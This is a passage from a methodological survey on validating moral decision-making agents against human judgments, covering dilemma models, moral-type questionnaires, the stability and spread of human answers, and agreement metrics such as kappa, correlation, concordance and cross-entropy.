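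Baron and Goodwin also raise the order of the processes as a problem. Process dissociation and the CNI model both assume that people respond to outcomes first, and to the rule only if outcomes don't determine their response. If the rule came first in process dissociation, the person who rejects the harm in 85% of congruent and 45% of incongruent dilemmas would have a D of 0.45 and a U of about 0.73, instead of 0.75 and 0.40. Classifying people by the larger number would then make this person a consequentialist instead of a deontologist. The right order can't be determined from the person's answers, because both orders fit them perfectly.

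Gawronski and colleagues defend the model by citing evidence that its parameters predict moral behaviour. That would be surprising if the parameters only reflected how people read confusing stories, but it doesn't show that each parameter measures what its name suggests.

### Later tests of the model

In *Norm conflicts and morality*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) rewrote the dilemmas to meet some of these objections. In their reversed versions, an assistant has started the harmful action, believing the participant wanted it, so the participant can stop it without defying anyone. Participants could also skip a dilemma if they were undecided. In the main experiment, 787 people answered 24 dilemmas in two sessions a week apart.

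The new dilemmas reduced the number of answers that went against both consequences and norms, which suggests that Baron and Goodwin were at least partly right about the old ones. But the CNI model still fitted badly. It uses a single C for all four types of dilemma, although the sacrifice saves five lives in the incongruent ones and brings only a trivial benefit in the congruent ones. The two kinds are unlikely to engage people's concern for consequences equally often. It also uses a single N, whether the norm forbids an action or requires the person to stop it. Versions with separate values for different types of dilemma predicted the answers better.

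Another problem is that the CNI model doesn't allow for people feeling torn, because consequences override norms whenever both come to mind. With a skip option and single values for C and N, the model predicts that people will skip equally often whether or not consequences and norms conflict, but participants skipped more often when the two conflicted. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer proposed a model in which a person can notice the conflict and then either skip the dilemma or resolve it. A person who resolves it favours consequences with probability C / (C + N). This model predicted the answers better still.

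Even without the conflict step, the version with separate values has 14 parameters, but each participant gave only 24 answers. The estimates for any one person therefore depend heavily on the other participants' answers.

### Questionnaires

Researchers can also have people rate general statements instead of judging dilemmas. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, by Guy Kahane and colleagues, has nine such statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Seakgwa (2024) explains in *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users' Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents* that the scale has two parts. One measures instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good. The other measures impartial beneficence, the readiness to promote everyone's welfare equally, including distant strangers', even when this requires personal sacrifice. Sacrificial dilemmas measure only instrumental harm, so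 they miss much of what utilitarian philosophers recommend.

A single score for the whole scale also hides the difference between beneficence and harm. Seakgwa describes a rule from the scale's developers that classified everyone who averaged above the midpoint of 4 as a utilitarian and everyone else as a deontologist. Five of the nine statements concern beneficence and four concern harm. Someone who rated every beneficence statement 7 and every harm statement 1 would average 4.3 and count as a utilitarian, despite rejecting all harm for the greater good. Someone with the opposite ratings would average 3.7 and count as a deontologist, despite accepting such harm.

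Philosophers should be among the people most likely to have clear ethical orientations. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. Respondents rated how important 11 factors are to their moral thinking, including people's intentions, their respect for duties and the suffering they cause. A clustering program then grouped respondents who gave similar answers. The researchers had set the number of groups at three to match utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, which focuses on character.

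| Group | Share of respondents | Mean virtue rating | Mean deontology rating | Mean utilitarianism rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 58.0% | 6.02 | 5.47 | 5.93 |
| Deontology | 13.5% | 4.78 | 5.15 | 3.75 |
| Utilitarianism | 28.5% | 4.37 | 3.60 | 5.53 |

The "virtue ethicists" rated the deontological statements higher than the "deontologists" did, and the utilitarian statements higher than the "utilitarians" did. They may think that intentions, duties and consequences all matter, or they may tend to give high ratings, but neither would make them virtue ethicists in particular.

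Each respondent also judged drivers in two everyday stories. In one, a parent rushing a child to school reaches a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive and either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school after a minor accident. Across the stories, obeying the traffic rules raised the driver's rating by 2.73 points on a ten-point scale, and a good outcome raised it by 1.08. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much weight they gave to character, rules or outcomes.

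Pflanzer and colleagues suggest that people share intuitions about driving whatever moral theory they hold. They may be right, but their study was a weak test of this. In the other story, about taking a cat to the vet, the features the researchers varied explained almost none of the variation in judgments. Each respondent also gave only two ratings, which are too few to work out how much weight that person gives to three features. If the questionnaire put people into the wrong groups, the groups would look alike even if orientation mattered a great deal.

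### From scores to types

All of these instruments produce scores, so a researcher who wants two groups has to choose a cutoff. A common choice is a median split, which puts everyone above the median score in one group and everyone below it in the other. This always produces two equal groups, even if all the participants are committed utilitarians, and a person's label can change depending on who else takes part.

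With process dissociation, a consequentialist would be someone with a high U and a low D, and a deontologist would be the reverse. But U and D are almost unrelated. If their correlation is 0.10 and the scores follow a normal distribution, splitting both at the median leaves about 53% of people high on both or low on both, so they would fit neither label.

The scores are also imprecise. Conway and Gawronski used ten dilemmas of each kind. Suppose a person's answers are independent and their true probabilities of rejecting the harm in the two kinds are 0.85 and 0.45, so their true U is 0.40. The estimate of U has a standard error of about 0.19, so it could easily come out at 0.20 or 0.60. The original CNI model could not produce individual scores. Gawronski acknowledged in a discussion at Minds Online that it had too few dilemmas to do so, and later researchers added dilemmas or changed the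 statistics. A single session also can't show whether a person's tendency lasts.

Seakgwa's master's thesis at the University of Cape Town tackles software that has to give every user a label. It builds on Genet, a design for automated agents that lets users choose which moral theory their agent follows. Most users don't know the names of the theories, so Seakgwa made three prototypes to identify the right one for them. The prototypes chose among utilitarianism, deontology, egoism and divine command theory, on which right and wrong depend on God's commands.

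One prototype used existing questionnaires, including the Oxford scale. A second used short scenarios about values such as care and loyalty, and converted the answers into a predicted score on sacrificial dilemmas. The third presented thought experiments and counted how often the user chose each theory's principle. Of the twenty people who completed the study, three used the first prototype, nine the second and eight the third. To check the labels, Seakgwa had the users rate a plain statement of each theory and respond to seven new scenarios.

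The prototypes were similarly inaccurate, with no significant differences between them. The thought-experiment prototype labelled one user a deontologist after they chose the deontological principle three times, the utilitarian one twice and the egoist one once, but the user then agreed more with the statement of utilitarianism than with the statement of deontology. Two specialists in moral philosophy also took part, and the prototypes labelled both utilitarian. One described their view as probably a permissive rule utilitarianism, and the other as a mixture of utilitarianism, virtue ethics and the ethics of care. "Utilitarian" was the nearest available label for both, but it omits the virtue ethics and ethics of care in the second specialist's view.

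The classifications depended heavily on the cut-offs. Seakgwa lowered the cut-off for the values-based prototype to 1.58 after finding that 2.70, the average dilemma score from earlier research, produced implausibly few utilitarians. The prototype then labelled five of its nine users utilitarian. It would have labelled none of them utilitarian at 2.70, because their highest score was 2.16.

The two checks on the labels also hardly agreed with each other for deontology and utilitarianism. Across all 20 users, the correlation between agreeing with a theory's statement and siding with that theory in the scenarios was 0.04 for deontology and −0.04 for utilitarianism, compared with 0.44 for egoism and 0.67 for divine command theory. Even a correlation of 0.67 would put about 27% of people above the median on one check and below it on the other, assuming normally distributed scores.

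Seakgwa takes the results as some support for the view that ordinary people don't have one moral theory, but the study is too small to establish that. With 20 people, it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.60 or more. Utilitarianism and deontology had just one scenario each, plus another that counted toward one or the other. The checks may also have been as unreliable as the prototypes. Still, these labels aren't a good enough basis for configuring an agent.

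Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer had far more data and looked for types in a different way. After the dilemmas, their participants read about two fictional participants, one who had given a utilitarian answer and one who had given a deontological answer, who criticised each other. The real participants said whether they found each criticism compelling and whose work should earn approval, which determines who gets paid on the website they were using. They did this for harm as a means and for harm as a side effect. They also judged a dispute over whether personal sacrifice for the greater good is obligatory or merely permissible.

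Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer used a statistical model to group participants with similar answers, and found four groups. The largest, with 54.1% of participants, sided with the deontologist throughout, and 21.7% sided with the utilitarian throughout. Another 10.4% rejected harm as a means but accepted it as a side effect, in line with the doctrine of double effect. The remaining 13.7% had no strong leaning on harm but, unlike everyone else, thought the personal sacrifice was obligatory. Using only two labels would have misdescribed almost a quarter of these people. The researchers compared solutions with two, three and four groups, and four fitted best, so there may be more than four types.

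The groups' choices also support the distinction between instrumental harm and impartial beneficence. In a version of the switch case where participants could sacrifice themselves instead, the utilitarian group tended to sacrifice the stranger. Only the group that considered personal sacrifice obligatory tended to choose their own death. Within the utilitarian group, people with more psychopathic traits were less sensitive to consequences, so callousness alone doesn't explain the group's choices. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer conclude that the utilitarians do care about the greater good, but not enough to make large sacrifices themselves.

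These types partly predicted people's own answers to the dilemmas. For example, the deontological group was more sensitive to norms than the utilitarian group. But all four groups' answers depended on whether the harm was a means or a side effect, even though only the double-effect group had endorsed that distinction when judging others. An agent that consistently applied the utilitarian group's stated view would therefore disagree with some of that group's own answers.

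## Whose judgments the agent is compared with

The counting agent's scores so far compare it with one set of human judgments, the answers 70,000 website volunteers gave to hypothetical cases. Other people might have answered differently, and so might the same people a week later or in a real emergency, which would have given the same agent a different score.

### Which people

Students and members of online panels are the easiest people to recruit, so many references consist of their answers. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), a study of sacrificial dilemmas, used an online panel in which 95% of the final participants were British and 70% were women. Such samples are tolerable for the footbridge case, where nobody has special expertise. They are harder to defend for decisions about scarce organs, which doctors understand better than most people and patients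 have to live with.

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research on who should get a donor kidney. Kidney specialists seemed to prioritise patients' health and preferred to leave social considerations to policymakers. Patients in Britain and Australia thought that both medical facts and characteristics such as age were relevant. Another study found that ethicists, health professionals and the general public favoured different allocation policies, so no agent could match all three groups. Doctors can say how long a transplant is likely to last, but this doesn't give them any authority on how much it should matter whether a patient has children.

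### Hypothetical and real choices

Nearly all the human judgments used for comparison are answers to stories. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) tested whether students act as such answers suggest. Each of 192 students saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. After 20 seconds, the five mice would get a painful but nonlethal shock unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

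In the laboratory, 84% of participants pressed the button, but only 66% of the people who only read about the dilemma said they would. An agent that pressed it 66% of the time would match the hypothetical answers but fall 18 percentage points below the laboratory rate.

Both groups had also rated ten ordinary sacrificial dilemmas. These ratings predicted the readers' answers about the mice but not what the other students did in the laboratory. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour, but their results don't support so broad a conclusion. The ratings concerned how appropriate an action was, whereas the laboratory students had to make a decision. The laboratory group had also given their ratings one or two weeks earlier, while the readers had just given theirs. Few laboratory students refused to press the button, so there was little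 variation to predict, and they were on average 55% sure that no shock would come.

Bostyn and colleagues later replaced the mice with people. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive painful shocks or redirect the shock to a third, and this time the shocks were real. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted these choices, although Bostyn calls the connection "very modest" in an essay on the study, *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

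After watching the first shocks, participants faced the choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share out the pain. Others gave reasons that don't apply in standard trolley stories. One participant said that the pair at least had each other, while the third person was already unlucky to be sitting alone. An agent could do very well on trolley stories without having to consider who has already suffered or who has company.

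*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) also found that people's answers to hypothetical trolley dilemmas were statistically significant predictors of their choices in a game played four to five years later. In the game, which had 301 players, the trolley destroys other participants' one-dollar bonuses instead of killing people. Hypothetical answers therefore seem to capture something lasting about a person, although losing a dollar is far less serious than being killed. They are a poorer guide to how many people will act in a particular situation, as the experiment with mice showed.

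### The human ceiling

The human ceiling is the best score an agent could be expected to reach, given how much people disagree with one another and with themselves. Without it, a score such as the counting agent's 66% is hard to interpret.

One can start by measuring how often people agree with one another. In the switch case, 81% of respondents would act, so two randomly chosen respondents give the same answer with probability 0.81² + 0.19², or 69%. In the footbridge case, with 51% in favour, the probability is 50%. The average across the two cases is 60%, so the counting agent agrees with people more often than people agree with one another.

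This result is less impressive than it sounds. The counting agent happens to give the majority answer in both cases, and no agent can do better without knowing whom it is being compared with. The highest score such an agent can get is therefore 66%, and an ordinary person would get 60%.

An agent can predict a person's judgments more accurately when it is given that person's identity, up to a limit set by how consistent the person is. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured this consistency by repeating questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of its two studies, 82 people saw six pairs of patients twice in every session, in changing layouts.

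In one pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years for a kidney. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Overall, 53% of the answers favored A, but each person gave their own more frequent answer 86% of the time, on average. An agent that always chose A would therefore match 53% of the answers, while one that always gave each person's usual answer would match about 86%.

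The 86% slightly overstates how stable people's answers are, because someone who flipped a coin all 20 times would still appear to have a usual answer and would give it about 59% of the time. Stability was at least 99% on the three pairs that Boerstler and colleagues designed to be uncontroversial, and lower on pairs that people found difficult.

Most studies can ask people only twice, and simple agreement between the two rounds understates the ceiling. A person who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will repeat their previous answer only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), since either answer may be the unusual one. An agent that always gives the person's usual answer would match them 86% of the time, more often than their own earlier answer does.

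Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 participants to rate six trolley-style sacrificial dilemmas on a seven-point scale, from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and to rate them again six to eight days later.

| | First to second round | Second to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between ratings | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Ratings that changed at all | 49% | 43% |
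| Ratings that crossed the midpoint | 14% | 12% |
| Footbridge ratings that crossed the midpoint | 10% | 7% |

The third round, another week later, had 241 participants. Between the first two rounds, 54% of participants reversed their view of at least one dilemma. If the random part of a rating is independent from week to week, an agent's expected correlation with a single round of ratings can be at most the square root of 0.66, or about 0.81.

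People may have changed their minds for good reasons, but only 16% said they had done so after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the reversals. Participants who had reversed a judgment once were also more likely to reverse one again, which would be surprising if they had reached a considered new view. Judgments about sacrificial dilemmas don't seem to be unusually unstable. Rehren found in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that they were about as stable as answers to two questionnaires on morality.

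When the reference is the share of people who would act in each dilemma, researchers can estimate the ceiling without asking anyone twice. They randomly split the respondents in half, calculate the shares in each half, and correlate the two sets across the dilemmas. Suppose this split-half correlation, r, is 0.80. Each half contains only half the data, so a standard correction, 2r / (1 + r), raises the estimate for the full sample to 0.89. The ceiling is the square root of 0.89, or about 0.94, which is the expected correlation with the observed shares for an agent that predicted the true shares exactly.

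Researchers can split the dilemmas instead of the people to find out how reliably a test measures each person. Cronbach's alpha is roughly the average reliability estimate over all such splits, and it was 0.86 for the ten dilemmas that Bostyn and colleagues used with their students. Neither kind of split shows whether people would answer the same way next week. A large sample of the wrong population can also have a high split-half correlation.

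### Answers that shift with training

Repeating a question reveals random changes in people's answers, but experience can also push everyone's answers in one direction. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025), participants chose which of two groups of hostages to save. The groups appeared as dice with small human figures inside the spots. In the first experiment, which had 130 participants, both groups always contained the same number of people, but one die had more spots and the other had more people in each spot. Some participants learned from feedback that the group with more spots was "correct", and others learned the opposite. After 30 rounds with feedback, they continued to apply the rule they had learned in 20 rounds without it.

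In the second experiment, one group was sometimes larger than the other. People followed the learned rule when it favoured the larger group, but they tended to save the larger group even when the rule favoured the smaller one.

The first experiment may not have changed anyone's moral views. Equal numbers were at stake, so participants could follow an arbitrary rule without making the outcome worse, and they may have given the answer the experimenters had called correct. The effect is a problem for validation either way, because if a researcher gives people feedback or worked examples before collecting their judgments, some of the reference judgments may reflect what the researcher has just taught them.

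### What the answers leave out

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public to find out how people reach their decisions about kidneys. They asked which features of a patient should matter, then had participants choose between the patients in each of three pairs and explain their choices. One pair was a version of the evenly divided pair above, and 12 of the 20 participants chose patient A.

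The participants disagreed about which features were relevant. Many gave priority to patients with dependents, while others thought this unfair to people without children. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise treated features in a non-linear way. One counted dependents only as present or absent, reasoning that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Some considered waiting time only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. In hard cases, some decided by the most important feature alone and others added up points. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgments.

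Standard preference models leave out much of this. A typical one gives each patient a score and awards the kidney to the patient with the higher score:

score = w₁ × years gained + w₂ × dependents + w₃ × years waiting

The weights (w₁, w₂ and w₃) describe how much someone cares about each feature. In this model a second dependent always adds as much as the first, but one participant cared only whether there were any. The weight on dependents also can't vary with the patient's age, although two participants said that dependents matter only if they, or the patient, are young. And since the weights are fixed, the model can't represent someone who is still working out what they think.

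One participant described a rule that could defeat any scoring formula. They compared the years of life gained first, and considered dependents only if the years were close. Suppose that "close" means within five years, and that there are three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

A beats B and B beats C because the years in each pair are close, so dependents decide. But C beats A because a difference of eight years is not close. These preferences form a cycle, so no formula that gives each patient a single number can reproduce them.

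A weighted sum might still predict most people's choices well, and three pairs per person are too few to test this. People's explanations may also be inaccurate. When Keswani and colleagues showed participants descriptions of five strategies, many said weighing features was closest to their own, but could say only which features mattered more, not how much more.

### A majority label or the full spread

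Any group of respondents will give different answers to the same dilemma, so the researcher has to decide how to handle the disagreement. A common solution is to label each dilemma with the majority verdict and discard the other answers.

Combining people's judgments into one right answer per case makes scoring simple and filters out individual slips. It also loses little when people largely agree. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, had three people label 100 everyday dilemmas and settled differences by majority vote. The labellers' chance-corrected agreement on which option would benefit the person described was 0.92, so the majority vote hid little disagreement. Some decisions also require a single answer. A kidney can go to only one patient, and as Keswani and colleagues point out, combining people's preferences allows a policy to treat everyone uniformly.

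Majority labels are stable only where people agree. If 51% of a population would push the man off the footbridge, a random sample of 100 people has about a 38% chance of containing a majority against pushing, so another researcher could repeat the study properly and get the opposite label.

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection as Snoswell and colleagues, that there is often no single correct answer. They add that people who want advice about a hard case may benefit from hearing several views. They collected posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. Each judgment includes a verdict (acceptable or unacceptable) and a rationale.

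For every dilemma, Russo and colleagues asked each language model for as many judgments as people had given. They measured the gap as the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable. If 60% of commenters and 90% of a model's answers found it acceptable, the gap would be 30 points. GPT models had an average gap of about 25 points and Claude models about 28. A panel that combined the answers of different models had the smallest gap, at 22 points. Telling the models to answer as Reddit users of a particular age and gender did not reduce the gap.

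These averages are hard to interpret on their own. The dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas at each level of consensus, from near-even splits to near-unanimity. An agent that always gave the majority verdict and a program that flipped a coin would therefore both have an average gap of about 25 points.

The breakdown by consensus is much more informative. The models matched people well when over 90% of commenters agreed, but the gap between models and people grew as consensus fell. On the most divided dilemmas, it reached about 34 points for GPT models and 30 for the panel, because the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time they were asked, usually "acceptable". The coin-flipping program would show the opposite pattern, with its smallest gap on the most divided dilemmas. Models also did worse at a setting that removes most of the randomness from their answers, which suggests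 that too little variation was part of the problem.

The models' rationales were also less varied than people's. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of the values in their rationales, compared with 35% for people's ten most common values.

To prevent the models from recognising posts in their training data, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each dilemma in a more abstract form. The models therefore read a different version from the commenters, and some of the gap may come from details that the rewriting removed. The commenters had chosen which posts to answer and could see earlier replies, which makes them an unusual sample even of Reddit users. The models tested are also now old.

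Russo and colleagues then gave the models sets of values, sampled from those people had mentioned in dilemmas on similar topics. This reduced the average gap to 8 points, and to 5 on the divided dilemmas. The 5-point gap is surprisingly small, because with 32 answers per dilemma, even a model with exactly the right probabilities would miss an even split by about 7 points by chance. The divided dilemmas may have had more answers than average. The values also came from all the human rationales in the dataset, including those for the dilemmas used in the test.

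Matching the spread of human judgments has a practical drawback that majority labels avoid. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that most people ask for advice only once. If human judgments were evenly split, an agent that reproduced the split perfectly would tell about half of the users who asked that their behaviour was acceptable and tell the rest that the same behaviour was not. Russo and colleagues suggest a single reply that sets out several views, but such a reply could not be scored by comparing verdicts.

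How much a majority label hides also depends on why people's answers differ, and asking the same people again helps show why. In the kidney pair that split 53 to 47, people gave their usual answer 86% of the time, so most of the split came from lasting disagreement between them. If they had done so only about as often as someone flipping a coin (59%), an agent that matched the split would have been copying people's indecision.

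## How agreement is measured

The counting agent's answers to two trolley cases scored 100% when compared with the majority's answers and 66% when compared with individual people's. Researchers can use many other measures, and an agent can do almost perfectly on one and badly on another. The choice of measure depends partly on whether the human judgments are recorded as verdicts, ratings or the shares of people who gave each answer.

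### Matching verdicts

Percentage match is the share of cases in which the agent gives the same verdict as the reference. Suppose most people answer "do not act" in 80 of 100 cases, and an agent always answers "do not act". The agent matches the majority verdict 80% of the time without using any information about the cases.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed match with the match expected by chance, given how often each side uses each answer:

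κ = (observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

People answer "do not act" 80% of the time and the agent does so 100% of the time, so the chance match is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. This equals the observed match, so kappa is 0. A second agent recommends acting in 20 cases and also matches people in 80 cases (10 where both choose to act and 70 where neither does), but its chance match is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Its kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38.

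Kappa depends on the mix of cases, which makes it hard to compare across datasets. Take an agent that matches people 90% of the time and recommends acting as often as they do. Its kappa is 0.80 if people favour acting in half the cases, but 0.44 if they favour it in a tenth. Kappa also counts every mismatch equally, so disagreeing with 99% of people lowers the score as much as disagreeing with 51%.

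When one answer is rare, researchers can use the F1 score, which ignores the cases where both sides give the common answer. If "act" is the rare answer:

F1 = 2 × both act / (2 × both act + only the agent acts + only people act)

The agent that never acts gets an F1 of 0, and the second agent gets 20 / 40, or 0.5. F1 and percentage match can differ widely in practice. *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* tested whether versions of GPT-4 could detect six moral themes, such as care and loyalty, in 16,123 Reddit comments. The models' labels matched human labels on 90–98% of comments, depending on the theme, mainly because most comments didn't contain the theme and the models correctly left them unlabelled. But GPT-4's F1 for care was only 0.53.

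### Matching ratings

In many studies, humans and agents rate how acceptable an action is instead of answering yes or no. The usual measure of agreement is then Pearson's correlation, r, which is the covariance of the two sets of ratings divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 whenever the ratings, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, whatever the line's slope or height.

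Suppose people rate five actions 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale of acceptability, and an agent rates them 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6. Each of the agent's ratings is 3 plus half the human rating, so the correlation r is 1. But people rate two of the actions as unacceptable, below the midpoint of 4, and the agent rates none of them below it.

Mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the ratings, shows this. The gaps are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, so the mean error is 1 point. But an agent can keep this error fairly low by always giving a middling rating.

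Lin's concordance coefficient also requires the ratings themselves to agree:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (human variance + agent variance + squared difference in means)

In the example, the covariance is 1, the variances are 2 and 0.5, and the means are 4 and 5, so the concordance is 2 / (2 + 0.5 + 1), or about 0.57. Software that calculates variances by dividing by one less than the number of cases gives 0.61. The denominator is the mean squared gap if the two sets of ratings were paired at random, so concordance works much like kappa for ratings.

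Adding two more agents shows how the measures can disagree:

| Agent's ratings | r | Mean absolute error | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | Undefined | 1.2 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 4, 6, 5 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Of the two agents that respond to the cases, the one in the bottom row has the lower correlation but is closer to people on both other measures. Correlation is still useful if the researcher plans to rescale the agent's ratings. Subtracting 3 from the first agent's ratings and doubling the result would reproduce the human ratings exactly. But the researcher needs human ratings on some cases to find that correction and on other cases to test it.

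Correlation and concordance can also both be high just because the cases differ greatly. Suppose people rate three bad acts −4, −3 and −2 and three good acts 2, 3 and 4. If an agent rates the same acts −2, −3, −4, 4, 3 and 2, it separates good from bad but reverses the order within each group, and both measures are still 0.86.

### A correlation of 0.95

These weaknesses matter for a well-known result from 2023. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with average human ratings from earlier psychology studies and found a correlation of 0.95. According to *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, each prompt included a few rated examples from a separate set of 16 scenarios. Axios reported in *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) that the model's responses "correlated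 95%" with human ones, which a reader could easily take to mean agreement 95% of the time.

A correlation of 0.95 shows that GPT-3.5 put the scenarios in nearly the same order as people did on average. The ratings themselves could still have differed. The correlation also doesn't measure how well the model could predict any one person's ratings, because averaging removed the disagreements between people. The scenarios ranged from good deeds to serious harm, so much of the correlation could have come from telling the two apart.

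*ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments*, a *Scientific Reports* paper by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues, examines the gaps between model and human ratings. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the researchers had two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, rate 60 situations, including moral, immoral and neutral ones, and compared the results with average ratings from 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

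One model used only nine different scores across the 60 situations and the other used 16, whereas the human averages took 57 different values. Some of this difference is expected, because averages of many people's ratings rarely coincide exactly, while a single person rating on a nine-point scale could use at most nine scores. The repeated scores are still a problem for a researcher who wants the model to predict the average, because the model gives the same score to situations that people rate differently.

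A partial replication of the 2023 result shows both problems in the individual ratings. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of the original scenarios and collected new ratings from people and four language models, on a scale from −4 to 4. When the scenarios kept their original meaning, the models' ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.97 to 0.99. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.99, but its published ratings differed from the human ones by 0.9 points on average and were more extreme in 29 of the 30 scenarios.

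GPT-4o-mini's correlation with human ratings, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.56 for the 14 acts that people rated negatively and about −0.09 for the 16 they rated positively. The model's ratings therefore gave almost no indication of which good acts people considered better, although people's averages for those acts differed little, all falling between 2.4 and 3.4. The overall correlation of 0.99 comes almost entirely from telling good acts from bad ones.

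The best model can also depend on the measure. For *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, a follow-up to the original study, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 727 Americans rate 144 scenarios on the same scale. GPT-5 had the highest correlation with people's average ratings, at 0.97, but the smaller model Qwen-3-32B had the lowest mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps), at 0.57 compared with 1.00 for GPT-5. GPT-5 might therefore suit a researcher who needs only the order of the scenarios, while Qwen is the better choice for one who needs the ratings themselves.

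The follow-up also measured how far the model's ratings were above or below human ratings on average. GPT-5 showed no significant bias in either direction, but positive and negative gaps cancel in such a test, so a model can pass it while rating every good act a point too high and every bad act a point too low.

Some gap between a model's ratings and the human averages is unavoidable because those averages are estimates. When Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split their participants in half, the two halves' averages differed by 0.23 points on a typical scenario. This difference is a more useful standard than statistical significance, because the gaps between the human halves were also significantly greater than zero in every split. GPT-4o-mini's mean gap of 0.9 points in the replication is about four times as large, although the two studies used different scenarios and participants.

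### Matching the spread of answers

If 55% of people favour one side in each case, an agent that always picks that side matches every majority label. But because it picks that side 100% of the time, it overstates human support for that side by 45 percentage points.

Total variation distance measures this error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the human and agent shares for each possible answer. Here it is (0.45 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.45. With only two answers, it equals the gap that Russo and colleagues used for the Reddit dilemmas.

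Cross-entropy is another option if the agent gives a probability for each answer. It averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent assigned to the answer each person gave:

cross-entropy = −Σ (human share × ln agent probability)

The agent does best by stating the true human shares. In the 55–45 example, its results for four different probabilities are:

| Agent's probability of the majority answer | Match with a random person | Total variation distance | Cross-entropy |
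|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.05 | 0.693 |
| 55% | 50.5% | 0 | 0.688 |
| 90% | 54.0% | 0.35 | 1.094 |
| 100% | 55.0% | 0.45 | Infinite |

An agent gets the highest percentage match by always giving the majority answer, even when people are closely divided, so a developer who tunes an agent to maximise this score will get one that doesn't reflect how divided people are. Cross-entropy becomes infinite if the agent gives zero probability to even one answer that people chose. Researchers who estimate the probabilities by running an agent 100 times therefore have to decide how to treat answers that never came up.

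Cross-entropy also can't fall below a minimum set by human disagreement. That minimum is 0.688 for a 55–45 split and 0 for a unanimous verdict, so a higher cross-entropy on a more controversial set of dilemmas doesn't necessarily mean the agent did worse. Subtracting the minimum gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect agent on any dataset. The coin-flipping agent in the top row is only 0.005 above the minimum because the people in this example are nearly evenly split. It would do much worse on cases where people largely agree.

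When a dilemma has more than two answers, the distance also depends on how the researcher groups them. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* cites a trolley study that gave bilingual students three options: 26.9% chose to push the man, 34% to flip the switch, and 39.2% to do nothing. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose the switch. An agent that always chose the switch would miss the most popular answer, and its total variation distance from the students would be about 0.66. If the researcher combined pushing and switching into "act", the same agent would match the majority, and the distance would fall to about 0.39.

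Total variation distance treats all different answers as equally far apart, which makes it a poor fit for rating scales. If everyone rates an action 4, an agent that always answers 5 and an agent that always answers 7 both have a distance of 1. Earth mover's distance is the smallest average number of scale points the agent's answers would have to move to match the human ones, so it is 1 for the first agent and 3 for the second. It also detects disagreements that can't be seen by comparing averages. If half of people answer 1 and half answer 7, an agent that always answers 4 matches the human average, but its earth mover's distance is 3.

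The Jensen–Shannon distance compares both sets of shares with their average, so it is never infinite, as cross-entropy can be. Like total variation distance, it ignores the order of the ratings, but its values are harder to interpret. For the agent that always sides with the 55%, it is about 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

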